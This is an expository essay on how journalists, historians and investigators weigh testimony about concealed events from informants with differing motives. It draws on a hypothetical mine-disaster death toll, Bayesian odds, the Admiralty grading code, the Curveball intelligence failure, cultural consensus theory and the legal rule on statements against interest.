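# How observers verify concealed events using informants with differing incentives

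## Why concealed events are hard to establish and who can testify to them

When the people responsible for an event hide it or dispute what happened, outside observers who want the truth usually have to get it from other people. These observers include journalists, historians, accident inspectors and researchers who study the failures of AI systems. Documents and physical traces help where they survive, but often someone has withheld or altered them. Observers then have to decide how far to believe informants who know different things and who gain or lose by what they say.

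A concealed event is one that the people responsible for it try to hide from outsiders. A disputed event is one that everyone agrees happened, though the parties give incompatible accounts of its size, timing or cause. Many cases fall between the two. In 2008 officials in the Chinese province of Shanxi announced that a natural landslide had killed 11 people. The New York Times' *Full of graft, China mining breeds death -- and secrecy* (2009) reports that, after a complaint on the internet, investigators found that rocks and waste from an iron mine had buried 41 villagers. Officials had admitted the event but hidden its scale and cause. Partial concealment of this kind may be harder to detect than total silence, because outsiders already have an explanation and no obvious reason to look for another.

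### What concealment does to evidence

Two weeks before that landslide, on July 14, 2008, explosives stored illegally in the Lijiawa coal mine in Hebei province ignited and killed 34 miners and a rescue worker. People nearby could hardly have missed the black smoke, the dozens of rescuers who searched for nine hours, or the relatives crowding the mine's gate, but the wider public heard nothing for almost three months.

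Xinhua's *35 killed in concealed July mine accident* (2008) reported that the mine's owners hid the bodies and silenced the next of kin with cash and threats, and that some village and county officials helped them. The owner had the dead cremated even where relatives wanted a burial, and the shaft was closed with truckloads of earth. Local officials pretended to investigate and issued a false report. The Independent's *Charges over mine accident cover-up* reported that county officials also paid journalists 2.6 million yuan, then about £230,000, to keep quiet. Most of the dead had come from Chongqing and Sichuan, far to the southwest, which probably made the deaths easier to hide because few neighbours would have noticed them missing.

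So the concealers destroyed physical traces, bought or frightened the witnesses, and supplied an official story in place of the missing evidence. After another Chinese mine disaster, in 2002, the victims' families were intimidated and moved to a different place every day as journalists arrived, according to press reports collected by China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong labour rights group. The families also received 60,000 yuan for each dead miner. An outsider cannot easily tell whether such a payment is compensation, a bribe for silence, or both.

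Records can be false long before anything goes wrong. When gas exploded in the Liushenyu mine in Shanxi in May 2026, killing at least 82 people, the official log listed 124 workers underground, but there were 247. The operator kept two sets of plans and two surveillance systems, one of each for inspectors, and sent subcontracted workers into hidden tunnels without location trackers, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Hidden tunnels, fake doors*. An outsider who asked for the paperwork would presumably have received documents that the company had prepared to agree with each other. After finding the maps and headcount boards wrong, government investigators asked the public for information through a hotline and a postal address, which were open for three weeks, as Global Times' *State Council investigation team opens public reporting channels* (2026) described.

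Authorities can also protect an official story by punishing newspapers that contradict it. In August 2005 the newspaper Henan Shang Bao reported the cover-up of a coal mine accident in the city of Ruzhou. The authorities suspended the paper for a month for "inaccurate reporting", and its news adviser came under pressure to resign, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Newspaper suspended after exposing mining accident cover-up* (2005). A penalty like that removes one source and gives every other editor a reason to print the official version. An observer who then finds the same death toll in ten papers still has only one source for it.

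Concealers can only falsify what they control, though. After an illegal phosphate dig in Huize county killed five people in May 2026, two local officials agreed to move the reported time of the accident from 2:30 to 4:30 in the morning. But the police, who kept their own log, had received an emergency call at 2:58, before the accident had supposedly happened (China Daily, *Two officials falsified time of Huize mine accident*, 2026).

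All of these cover-ups failed, and nobody can list the ones that worked. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The estimate is based on the collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen, after which its former clients came under extra scrutiny and frauds that might have stayed hidden came out. The figure does not carry over to mines, which are not listed companies, but it is a reason not to treat the lack of a scandal as a sign that nothing happened.

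### A mine, a death toll and four informants

Suppose a mining company announces that an underground collapse has killed three workers, but there are rumours in the town of more than ten deaths. The observer, a journalist from the capital, can reach a doctor at the local hospital whom she has known for years, a supervisor who still works at the mine, an engineer whom the company dismissed soon after the accident, and several bereaved families.

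The doctor is a trusted informant, meaning a source the observer has reason to consider honest and competent, independent of the present story. The journalist has checked the doctor's statements on other matters, and they were accurate. But the doctor knows only what reached the hospital, which excludes bodies taken straight from the shaft to a crematorium. If the doctor passes on a colleague's count in good faith, its accuracy still depends on the colleague. The doctor has little to gain by speaking and might lose their job if the county runs the hospital.

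The supervisor and the engineer are insiders, current or former members of the organisation under suspicion who have direct knowledge of the event. The supervisor knows who went down on that shift and who came up, which almost answers the journalist's question. But he could lose his job, and perhaps go to prison if he sent the men into a section he knew was unsafe. The engineer knows the mine workings and saw part of the rescue. The company can no longer dismiss her, but she has a grievance, and a high death toll would vindicate her.

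Insiders matter because they often expose what others conceal. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* and credited employees with revealing 19% of the cases. Industry regulators revealed 16%, the media and auditors 14% each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal securities regulator, 6%. In the published version (2010), they attributed the pattern partly to who had access to information and partly to who had money or reputation at stake.

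In 82% of the cases with named employees, the whistleblower alleged having been fired, having quit under duress or having had their duties significantly altered after speaking up, according to the finance magazine CFO. These accounts of retaliation are themselves testimony from people with an interest in the matter.

The bereaved families are residents, people outside the organisation who experienced or recorded the event's effects. Each family is nearly certain that one particular man is dead, but none knows the total, and they can say little about the cause. Their financial incentives differ. A family whose son is not on the company's list of three needs to prove that he died in the mine, while a family that has accepted payment for its silence may have to return the money if it talks. Fear can also keep people from talking. At Lijiawa, the wife of a miner who had missed the fatal shift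 told The New York Times that "no one dared report the accident because the owner was so powerful."

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose the doctor tells the journalist that more than ten people died. How far should that move her? Bayes' rule gives the answer in its most convenient shape when it is written with odds, which are one probability divided by another. Call the claim that more than ten died *A*, the claim that three died *B*, and the doctor's report *R*. Then

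$$\frac{P(A \mid R)}{P(B \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid A)}{P(R \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

where the upright bar means "given". The last fraction is the odds before the report, and the left-hand side is the odds after it. The fraction between them is the likelihood ratio: how probable the report is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

Suppose the journalist initially thinks the company's figure is four times as likely as the rumour. The odds on *A* are then 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. If more than ten died, she thinks there is a 60% chance that the doctor would have learned of it and would say so. If only three died, there is perhaps a 10% chance that the doctor would say the same thing, having heard the rumour and believed it. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.1, which is 6. If the doctor does say that more than ten died, multiplying 1/4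 by 6 gives new odds of 3 to 2, a probability of 60%.

A likelihood ratio of 6 makes the claim six times as likely as its rival only for someone who started at even odds. A colleague who started at 1 to 24 would accept the same ratio and end at 1 to 4. They can therefore disagree about the mine even though they agree entirely about the doctor. In *A defense of Columbo*, the physicist D'Agostini (2010) calls it a typical mistake to confuse the probability of the evidence given the claim with the probability of the claim given the evidence.

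He also insists that people revise their beliefs in light of both a fact and how it reached them. For the journalist, *R* is therefore "the doctor says more than ten died", said in a particular setting in answer to a particular question, rather than just "more than ten died".

If a report is just as probable under either claim, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The ratio for the town's rumour is close to 1, because after any fatal accident at a distrusted company, people will probably say that the real number is higher, whether or not it is. Concealment pushes the ratio for other evidence towards 1 as well. Once a company has paid the families and doctored the shift list, an outsider will hear "three" whichever claim is true. An informant's private interests can have much the same effect. Silence also becomes weak evidence, as at Lijiawa, where the quiet was about as likely with 35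 deaths and an owner determined to hide them as with no deaths. The police call in Huize was much stronger evidence, because a call at 2:58 would be next to impossible if the accident had happened at 4:30.

The 60% holds only if "more than ten" and "three" are the only possibilities, and the truth might be six. As D'Agostini points out, adding a third possibility doesn't change the odds between the original two, but it lowers the probability of each. The journalist also cannot measure the 10%, so she guessed it. The rule is useful because it requires her to make that guess openly and to ask how likely she would have been to hear this story if it were false.

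### Two older answers

Long before anyone wrote the rule in this form, the English philosopher John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690), set out what to consider in the testimony of others. His list, in the fifteenth chapter of book IV, has six entries:

1. the number of the witnesses
2. their integrity
3. their skill
4. the design of the author, where the testimony comes from a book
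5. the consistency of the parts and circumstances of the account
6. contrary testimonies

Most of the list applies to the mine. The doctor rates well for integrity and has the skill to say how a man died, though not what brought the roof down. The families provide many witnesses. The list has no separate entry for interest, but a few lines later Locke writes that a strange report earns more belief if those who tell it "have no interest to speak contrary to the truth".

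He contrasts testimony with a second ground for belief, how well a claim fits the hearer's own experience, and uses a story to show the two in conflict. A Dutch ambassador told the king of Siam that water in Holland sometimes froze so hard in winter that it would bear an elephant. The king replied that he had believed the ambassador's other tales because he seemed a sober, fair man, but was now sure he was lying. The king's initial odds on the claim were so close to zero that no ordinary witness could have raised them much, so he lowered his opinion of the ambassador instead. His reasoning was sensible given what he knew, but his conclusion was wrong. An observer who thinks it unthinkable that officials would hide 35 deaths will likewise conclude that an honest doctor who reports them is lying.

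Locke adds in the next chapter that testimony weakens each time it is passed on. Hundreds of people quoting one witness add no evidence to what that witness said. He writes that no precise rules can determine how much to believe a report, because reporters differ so much in their circumstances, temperaments and aims.

Lawgivers sought a firmer standard by requiring a minimum number of witnesses. The law of Moses required two or three to establish a charge, and the emperor Constantine brought the requirement into Roman law. He had already told judges not to admit the testimony of one person readily; on August 25, 334, he ruled that they should not hear a lone witness at all, however eminent. Adamczewski (2025), in *The Roman Rule Testis Unus Testis Nullus in the Canonical Codified Sources*, explains this as a change from treating such testimony as unreliable to treating it as inadmissible.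 The Latin phrase in the title means "one witness, no witness".

Medieval law in continental Europe went further, setting how many witnesses were needed to prove each type of claim and how many lower-class witnesses it took to cancel out one of higher rank, according to the legal scholar Laurence Tribe in *Trial by Mathematics*.

The rule against relying on a single witness had exceptions from the start. A year before his ban, Constantine had ordered judges to accept the word of a single bishop without question and to hear nobody else, though some scholars think this covered only matters the bishop had decided himself. The Catholic Church's 1917 code made an exception for a witness testifying about official duties. Its 1983 code added another for cases where the circumstances or the people involved justify relying on one witness. Both codes therefore allow something like a trusted informant,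 while modern corroboration rules keep a milder version of the old requirement.

Requiring two witnesses protects an accused person against a single lying or mistaken witness. The rule suits concealed events badly, because the party under suspicion can influence how many witnesses come forward. A company can defeat the rule by frightening everyone except the engineer, or satisfy it by briefing two supervisors. The cover-up at Lijiawa failed after one person described it on an internet chat site. Constantine's judge could not have heard that person's testimony. The central government could act on the post without treating it as proof, by sending in its own people. It later dismissed 25 local officials and put 22 of them under criminal investigation.

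## The trusted informant and the limits of trust

The journalist in the mine example trusts the doctor because the doctor's earlier statements proved accurate. That record answers only one of the questions that people run together when they call a source trusted:

- Was the informant placed to learn what happened?
- Can they judge what they saw?
- Are they honest about it?
- Have they been right before?

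An informant needs honesty, expertise and access to the evidence, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. An American professor living in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 noticed nothing unusual while people there were dying of anthrax, so however honest he was, he could not have reported the outbreak. Outside reviewers whom an AI developer invites to study an incident may likewise be honest and expert but see only the records that the developer shows them.

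Suppose the journalist is 95% sure that the doctor is honest and 90% sure that the doctor can judge the evidence, but only 40% sure that the doctor was in a position to learn the full death toll. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 34%. Certainty about the doctor's honesty would raise it only to 36%.

A past record is also easy to misread. An informant who repeats only what everybody already knows will have a nearly perfect record, but observers can learn little from it about how that person handles a rumour about a mine.

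### Choosing a key informant

Anthropologists often have to learn about a whole community from a few of its members, whom they call key informants. Researchers choose these people for what they know, rather than to be representative, as survey respondents are. In *The Key Informant Technique*, Tremblay (1957) remarked that few people had explained how to choose key informants, and described how he and his colleagues chose theirs in Stirling County, Nova Scotia, where they wanted to identify the poorest and richest communities.

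His ideal informant has a role that constantly exposes them to the information, has absorbed it, is willing to share it, can explain it to a social scientist, and has little personal bias, or at least one the researcher knows about. Researchers can determine only the role before meeting the person. The team therefore began with a list of 52 positions, including councillors, bankers, doctors and sawmill owners, and used the interviews to screen the people who held them.

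The researchers ended up with 28 informants. Some people held several of the listed positions, others turned out to know little, and two bankers needed permission from head offices in Montreal. Informants also suggested people who were not on the list. When one man gave surprisingly detailed accounts of families in one part of the county, the researchers asked how he knew. He cited fund-raising campaigns, a career as a newspaper reporter and work on local government committees. That question is worth copying because it tests whether an informant was in a position to know, even when the observer doesn't already know the answer.

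The technique can work well. In a 1955 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, Campbell compared the morale of ten submarine crews. Three informants who were not on board ranked the crews, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.9 (1 would be perfect agreement) with rankings from anonymous ballots of all the crew members. But many people could presumably observe the crews' morale, and nobody was paying the informants to misreport it.

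Relying on one person's view of a community is risky. Tremblay mentions a book about a Chinese village written from memory by someone born there. Readers of such a book have trouble separating the village's character from the author's. Adding informants helps less if they resemble each other. Most of the informants in Stirling County held positions of authority, so the team learned about poverty largely from people who lent to, employed or governed the poor. Referrals can make this worse, since people tend to recommend those they know and agree with. In *Whose Voices?*, Lokot asks who decides that an informant is "key" and points to the power and privilege surrounding such people.

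This bias becomes a serious danger when people are concealing an event. Tremblay's first criterion would have led an observer at the Lijiawa coal mine to village and county officials, some of whom were helping the owners hide the deaths.

### Grading the source and the story

Intelligence services have tried to make trust explicit by grading a report's source and its information separately. The best-known system, the Admiralty code, uses a letter for the source and a number for the information. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed it during the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it.

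| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The 2003 NATO standard, as reproduced by Valentina Dragos, uses an A for "a tried and trusted source". The number after the letter is supposed to reflect how well the report fits everything else the analyst knows. A strange story from an excellent source might therefore be rated A5, and a plausible story from a stranger might be rated F2.

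The US Army's manual told officers to assign the two grades independently. If an officer gives a report a better number because its source is good, a reader who uses both grades will count the source's record twice. But good sources tend to supply true information, and when an analyst knows nothing else about a report, the source's record is the best guide to whether it is true. The two grades can therefore match even when nobody has made a mistake.

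*Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) reports that in a field exercise from the 1960s, 87% of the reports rated on both scales received matching reliability and accuracy ratings (A1, B2, C3 and so on). B2 alone made up 74%, so that grade did little to distinguish one report from another.

Samet then gave 37 Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course the same written tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task, a computer fault had supposedly deleted one of a report's two grades, and the captains estimated how likely each possible value was, given the remaining grade. Ten captains answered as though the remaining grade carried no information about the missing one. The other 27 expected the two to match. When Samet asked the captains directly whether they could make the two judgments independently, 24 said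 no.

Another task presented 100 pairs of conflicting reports about which of two camps the enemy would attack. In each pair, one report had the better source grade and the other had the better information grade. The captains favored the report with the better information grade 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. Later experiments have not consistently found this preference.

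The captains ranked the grades similarly. When they assigned probabilities to the 25 combinations from A1 to E5, their rankings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.89. They agreed much less about how probable each grade made a report. For a report from a "fairly reliable" source, their estimates of the chance that it was true ran from 40% to 80%. For "not usually reliable" (grade D), they ran from 15% to 70%, so an officer could write D as a warning and a colleague could read it as mild encouragement.

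Irwin and Mandel argue in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* (2019) that such systems mask subjective judgment rather than guiding it. Samet proposed replacing the two grades with one probability that the report is true, while keeping a separate record of each source's performance. That would end the double counting. But "60%" alone would not show whether an implausible report came from a reliable source or a plausible one came from an unknown source, and an observer would investigate those two reports differently.

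### Curveball

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, after years of judging only that it could have them. They changed their judgment largely because of an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who described mobile facilities for producing germ agents. He fabricated his reports, according to *Case Study*, the chapter on Iraq in a US presidential commission's 2005 report.

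Curveball had fled to Europe and was talking to Germany's intelligence service. The Germans passed what he told them to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's agency for human sources, which distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans would not let Americans question him, saying that he refused to speak to Americans and, on several occasions, that he spoke no English.

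The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability* (2004) reported that only one American official met Curveball before the war, a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA who visited in May 2000. Curveball claimed to have been present at an accident with germ agents that killed several co-workers, and the visit was meant to establish whether he had been exposed to an agent or vaccinated against one. The results were inconclusive, but the officer noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and had a terrible hangover.

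The CIA later suspected that he had lied to gain permanent asylum. Before the war, a CIA manager had observed that he was more forthcoming while he needed help with resettlement, and that his reporting declined after he received the equivalent of a green card.

Nobody had established whether Curveball was honest or in a position to know what he reported, and he had no track record. Defense HUMINT considered itself a "conduit" and left it to the analysts to decide whether to believe him. The analysts found his reports detailed, technically sound and consistent with what they already thought about Iraq. These are reasons to take a story seriously, but they all depend on the story itself, so he was never a trusted informant in the sense used here. Under the Admiralty code, a source with no track record is graded F. *Case Study* reports that the October estimate instead described him as "credible",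 apparently meaning only that what he described was technically plausible.

Three other sources seemed to corroborate him, with one report each. The first, another asylum seeker, recanted in October 2003. The second came through the Iraqi National Congress, an opposition group. Defense HUMINT issued a notice in May 2002 that this source was a fabricator but did not withdraw his report, and by July analysts were using it again. The third described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars.

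Analysts also relied on physical evidence. Technical intelligence confirmed that some of the facilities the informant described existed, and American contractors found that his design would work. Each fact was probably only slightly more likely if his account was true than if it was false. A man who had worked in Iraq could know the buildings, and a chemical engineer could sketch a workable design, whether or not anyone had built one. At a heated meeting in December 2002, the CIA manager argued that the supporting evidence showed only that the informant had been to the place, but the analyst who disagreed appears to have won the argument.

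By then there had been plenty of warnings:

- In early 2001 the Germans reported that Curveball was "out of control" and that they could not find him.
- The same year, two foreign services noted that images of the site showed a wall across the path his trailers supposedly took.
- In April 2002 another foreign service wrote that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of what he said.
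- That autumn, according to a CIA division chief, a German representative told him over lunch that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and added that his service would deny this if pressed.

Analysts explained the wall by suggesting that Iraq had built a temporary structure to deceive American intelligence. Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so the idea was not absurd. But if analysts treat a clear path as support for the story and a blocked path as evidence of Iraqi concealment, images of the site cannot count against the story.

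The Germans let the United States use Curveball's information publicly but refused to certify it or hand over the interview transcripts, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented Curveball's claims about mobile laboratories to the United Nations Security Council. The commission found no evidence that CIA leaders had told him of the doubts.

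Analysts made the checks that settled the matter only after the invasion. Curveball's former supervisors said that he had been fired in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began. The supposed designers of the project had never heard of him. By January 2004, travel records confirmed that he was outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed the fatal accident. The CIA finally questioned him in March, and he could not explain the wall. In May it formally withdrew his reports.

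It is less clear how much of the false story came from Curveball himself. *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* (Los Angeles Times, 2005) reports that five senior German intelligence officials insisted he never claimed to have produced germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so, and that the Americans exaggerated. Their account is hard to reconcile with his story about the accident, and they had an obvious reason to shift the blame. If they were right, though, some of the error arose after he spoke, and a test of his honesty would have missed it.

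### Estimating competence from agreement

Agreement among informants can be analyzed more rigorously than by counting the people who agreed with Curveball. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, considered an ethnographer who knows neither the right answers to a set of questions nor which informants know them. Their model, cultural consensus theory, estimates both from the pattern of agreement. The University of Manchester's *Cultural consensus analysis* compares this to losing the answer key to a test and recovering it from the answers of the people who did best.

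The model gives each informant *i* a competence $D_i$, the probability that they know the answer to a question. Someone who does not know guesses among the $L$ possible answers. Two informants both know the answer with probability $D_i D_j$, in which case they are certain to agree. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they agree by luck with probability $1/L$. The proportion of questions on which they should agree is therefore

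$$m_{ij} = D_i D_j + \frac{1 - D_i D_j}{L}$$

Solving for the product of the competences gives

$$D_i D_j = \frac{L\,m_{ij} - 1}{L - 1}$$

The right-hand side is agreement corrected for guessing. With yes-or-no questions it is simply $2m_{ij} - 1$.

Suppose the journalist puts 100 yes-or-no questions about the mine to the supervisor, the engineer and the doctor. The supervisor and the engineer agree on 86, the supervisor and the doctor on 77, and the engineer and the doctor on 74. The corrected figures are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Multiplying the two that involve the supervisor and dividing by the third leaves the square of the supervisor's competence:

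$$D_{\text{supervisor}}^2 = \frac{0.72 \times 0.54}{0.48} = 0.81$$

The supervisor's competence is therefore 0.9, so the engineer's is 0.8 and the doctor's is 0.6. The journalist can now tell that the supervisor knows the most, even without knowing the correct answer to any of the questions.

She can then weigh their answers. An informant with competence $D$ answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability $(1 + D)/2$, so each answer has a likelihood ratio of $(1 + D)/(1 - D)$. The ratio is 19 for the supervisor, 9 for the engineer and 4 for the doctor. If she starts at even odds, and the engineer and the doctor say yes while the supervisor says no, the odds on yes become 9 × 4 to 19, or nearly 2 to 1.

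The model can give good results with as few as four informants in familiar cultural domains, according to *Culture as Consensus*. It assumes that every question has one right answer for everybody, that each informant is equally competent on all the questions, and that informants agree only because they know the truth or guess alike. The last assumption is reasonable when a researcher asks which plants people use to treat a fever, because a widely shared belief is close to what the researcher wants to know. But what everyone in a town says about an accident may be quite different from what happened.

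Suppose the company has briefed the supervisor and the engineer, and both repeat the official version on all 100 questions. The doctor answers honestly and agrees with each of them on 60. The corrected figures are 1 for the briefed pair and 0.2 for each pair that includes the doctor. The formula then gives the two briefed witnesses a competence of 1 and the doctor 0.2, so the doctor's word has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If the company had briefed the doctor too, all three would score 1. The scores are the same whether informants agree because they all know the truth or because they all repeat one source, so the journalist has to find out separately whether hers have been talking to each other or to the company.

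### Using a trusted informant

Tremblay's team treated what their informants told them as a starting point, using it to design a sample survey of the county and to choose communities for closer study. The survey and the closer study would also show whether the informants had been right. An observer of a concealed event can use a trusted informant in much the same way.

The doctor may know which nurse was on duty, who drove the ambulance and which families came to the hospital. These people saw things that the doctor did not. The journalist should also look for witnesses without the doctor's help, because the doctor's acquaintances may have heard about the deaths from the doctor.

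A trusted informant can also help interpret other witnesses. If a widow refuses to talk, the doctor may know that her brother still works at the mine, which could explain a silence that an outsider might take to mean she has nothing to say. If three families use the same unusual phrase, the doctor might recognise it as the company's wording. These are only the doctor's readings, but the journalist can test them with further questions.

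The doctor is probably most useful as a source of claims that the journalist can check elsewhere. Even Curveball supplied many such claims, including the layout of a site, the names of colleagues and the year of an accident, and checking them exposed him. "More than ten died" is hard to check directly, but the journalist can compare "Seven bodies arrived between three and five on Tuesday morning" with the ambulance log. If the log shows the same seven arrivals and was kept by someone the company could not influence, she no longer has to rely on the doctor's word for those seven.

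## How an informant's interests change the weight of a statement

The journalist can use the ambulance log to confirm how many bodies reached the hospital, but she still doesn't know how many went elsewhere. The dismissed engineer, the supervisor and the company could tell her, and each would gain or lose something if she believed them. If she refused to rely on anyone with a motive, she would have almost nobody left to ask. It is more useful to work out how each motive affects the likelihood ratio, since an interest can change either of its two probabilities.

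### The mine again, with motives

We now leave the doctor out and start again from odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) that more than ten men died rather than three. All the figures that follow are invented.

The engineer accuses the company of hiding more than ten deaths. If the accusation is true, she has a 90% chance of making it. If it is false, she still has a 50% chance of making it, because she is angry and has heard the rumour. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.5, or 1.8, which raises the probability that the accusation is true from 20% to about 31%.

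The supervisor then admits in private that more than ten died. He had perhaps a 20% chance of saying this if it was true, since it could cost him his job and his freedom. If it was false the chance was about 1%, because he would be running the same risks for a lie. His ratio is 20, and the probability rises to about 90%. When the journalist asks the company, it denies everything. It would do so with a probability of 0.8 if more than ten had died and 0.99 if only three had, so the denial lowers the probability only to about 88%. In odds, the whole calculation is

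$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{0.9}{0.5} \times \frac{0.2}{0.01} \times \frac{0.8}{0.99} \approx 7.3$$

The supervisor was much less likely than the engineer to speak, yet his statement carries about eleven times as much weight as hers. If the engineer had had no grievance and would have made a false accusation only 5% of the time, her likelihood ratio would have been 18, nearly as high as his.

The same figures also give the weight of each informant's failure to make the expected statement:

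| Informant | Statement | Ratio if made | Ratio if not made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | More than ten died | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Supervisor | More than ten died | 20 | 0.81 |
| Company | Only three died | 0.81 | 20 |

If an angry engineer declines to accuse her old employer of hiding deaths, that is good evidence that the employer didn't hide them. On its own, her silence would cut the original 20% probability of hidden deaths to about 5%. The supervisor's silence would mean very little, because he would probably keep quiet whether or not the company had hidden deaths. If a company that always denies accusations does not deny this one, that is some evidence that the accusation is true.

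Multiplying the ratios assumes that the three statements are independent given the truth, meaning that if she knew what had happened, hearing one statement would not help her predict the others. If the supervisor got his number from the engineer, she would be counting the engineer's number twice. The answer also depends heavily on the 1%, which is the hardest figure to estimate. If it were 5%, the supervisor's ratio would fall to 4 and the final probability to about 59%.

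### Statements against interest

Lawyers call an admission like the supervisor's a statement against interest. Courts normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and used to prove that its content is true, because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. Rule 804(b)(3) of the US *Federal Rules of Evidence* makes an exception for a statement so damaging to the speaker's property, money, legal claims or freedom from liability that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The speaker must also be unavailable to testify, as *Facially Exculpatory Yet Inherently Incriminating* (2019) explains, and someone who invokes the constitutional right to silence counts as unavailable. In a criminal case, other circumstances must clearly support a statement that exposes the speaker to prosecution.

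New Jersey Courts explain the exception on the grounds that people do not knowingly make a statement that harms them unless it is true. They trust this principle enough not to require that the speaker be unavailable. In the mine calculation, the principle corresponds to the claim that the 1% is small. But the federal rule refers only to what the speaker believed. The supervisor's risk is a reason to think he is sincere, but he may still have miscounted.

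A confession may also contain statements that don't harm the speaker's interests. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a man's rented car, and he told them he was carrying it for somebody else. The Supreme Court held that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker. Justice O'Connor observed that mixing falsehood with truth is one of the most effective ways to lie, and that self-incriminating truth is especially persuasive. If the supervisor says "twelve died, and the owner ordered them in", the first half may be against his interest, but the second shifts blame to the owner, so the journalist should give them separate ratios.

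Courts have also disagreed about how much it proves that a statement goes against the speaker's interests. A committee note to an amendment of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, proposed in about 2003, warned judges against counting this twice, first to classify the statement as against interest and then as a sign that it is reliable. Since December 2024, judges in criminal cases under the federal rule must consider all the circumstances of the statement, along with any evidence that supports or undermines it. Colorado still limited its judges to factors intrinsic to the statement when a state committee considered a similar change, according to Colorado Judicial Branch (2025). The federal approach suits an observer better, because if the journalist has a payroll list that contradicts the supervisor, she has no reason to ignore it while she judges his sincerity.

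Historians use the same idea without the rules of admissibility. New Testament scholars call it the criterion of embarrassment and argue, for example, that early Christians are unlikely to have invented the baptism of Jesus by John, because it seems to put Jesus below John. The French historians Langlois and Seignobos accepted the principle in their *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898) but called it dangerous to use. When Charles IX of France declared himself responsible for the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of Protestants in 1572, they argued, he was boasting rather than confessing. An author's idea of his own interest or honour may differ from a later reader's, so a historian has to establish what harm the statement could have done its author at the time, given the audience he had in mind.

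### Motives the observer cannot see

Suppose the journalist was wrong to think the supervisor had nothing to gain, because prosecutors had promised not to charge him if he gave evidence against the owners. He might then have a 60% chance of reporting more than ten deaths if that was true and a 10% chance if it was false. These chances are three times and ten times what they were without the promise, so the ratio between them drops from 20 to 6. With the engineer's accusation already counted, his admission would raise the probability of more than ten deaths to about 73%, instead of 90%.

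Immunity can still be worth granting, because without it he would probably have said nothing. If he stayed silent even with immunity, his silence would have a ratio of 0.4 divided by 0.9, or about 0.44, which is much more informative than silence from a frightened man.

If the supervisor wants revenge on the owner enough to give up his job for it, losing the job no longer shows that he is sincere. The same can be true if he is paid by a rival company or by a lawyer who wants more claimants. Curveball may have given his reports to get asylum. Paying an informant for his time, whatever he says, does less harm than offering a reward that depends on his answer, though he may still guess which answer will bring the journalist back.

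A small admission that protects a larger secret is harder to spot, because it does harm the party that makes it. The Shanxi officials who blamed a natural landslide admitted to a disaster, but a much smaller one than the mine had caused. Suppose the company in the example now admits to five deaths. It might do so with a probability of 0.4 if five men died, and 0.3 if twelve died and reporters were asking questions. The admission is strong evidence against the original figure of three, since a company would hardly invent two deaths. But the ratio of the two probabilities is 0.75, so the admission barely helps the journalist choose between five and twelve. Such an admission sets a minimum, which the party making it usually hopes people will treat as the total.

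The journalist can look for hidden motives by asking the supervisor whether anyone has promised him anything and what would happen to him if she printed his name. She can also check dates. If he told his brother about the deaths before the prosecutors made their offer, the offer cannot have been his reason for doing so. She should also consider what else he could have said, because an admission that seems more damaging to him than silence may be the least damaging account he can still give once the bodies have been found.

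### Silence when facts can be proved

Economists have found that when a listener knows her informants' motives, how much she can learn from them depends largely on whether she can check what they tell her.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considered a salesman who may conceal facts about his product but cannot misreport them. His commission rises with the quantity sold, so he wants the buyer to think well of the product. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium, where each side responds as well as it can to the other, the salesman reveals every fact that matters, including the unfavorable ones.

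Suppose the mining company holds a genuine shift list that would prove the death toll, which everyone knows is between three and twelve. If three had died, the company would publish the list at once, so if it doesn't publish, people can infer that at least four died. A company with four deaths would anticipate this and publish too, because it would rather prove four than let people imagine anything from four to twelve. People can then infer from silence that at least five died. The same reasoning applies to each higher number until only a company with twelve deaths has no reason to publish, so everyone can infer from its silence that twelve died.

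Milgrom's proof is shorter. Let $\theta$ be the quality of the product, $x$ the facts the salesman holds and $r(x)$ what he reports. He will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full facts would, so for every $x$

$$E[\theta \mid x] \le E[\theta \mid r(x)]$$

A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so the two sides have the same mean. If the right-hand side were ever larger, its mean would be larger too. The two sides are therefore equal everywhere, which means the salesman conceals nothing relevant to quality.

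The argument needs several things to be true:

- The company can hide the list but cannot forge it.
- The journalist knows that the list exists, so she notices when the company withholds it.
- Publishing it costs the company nothing.
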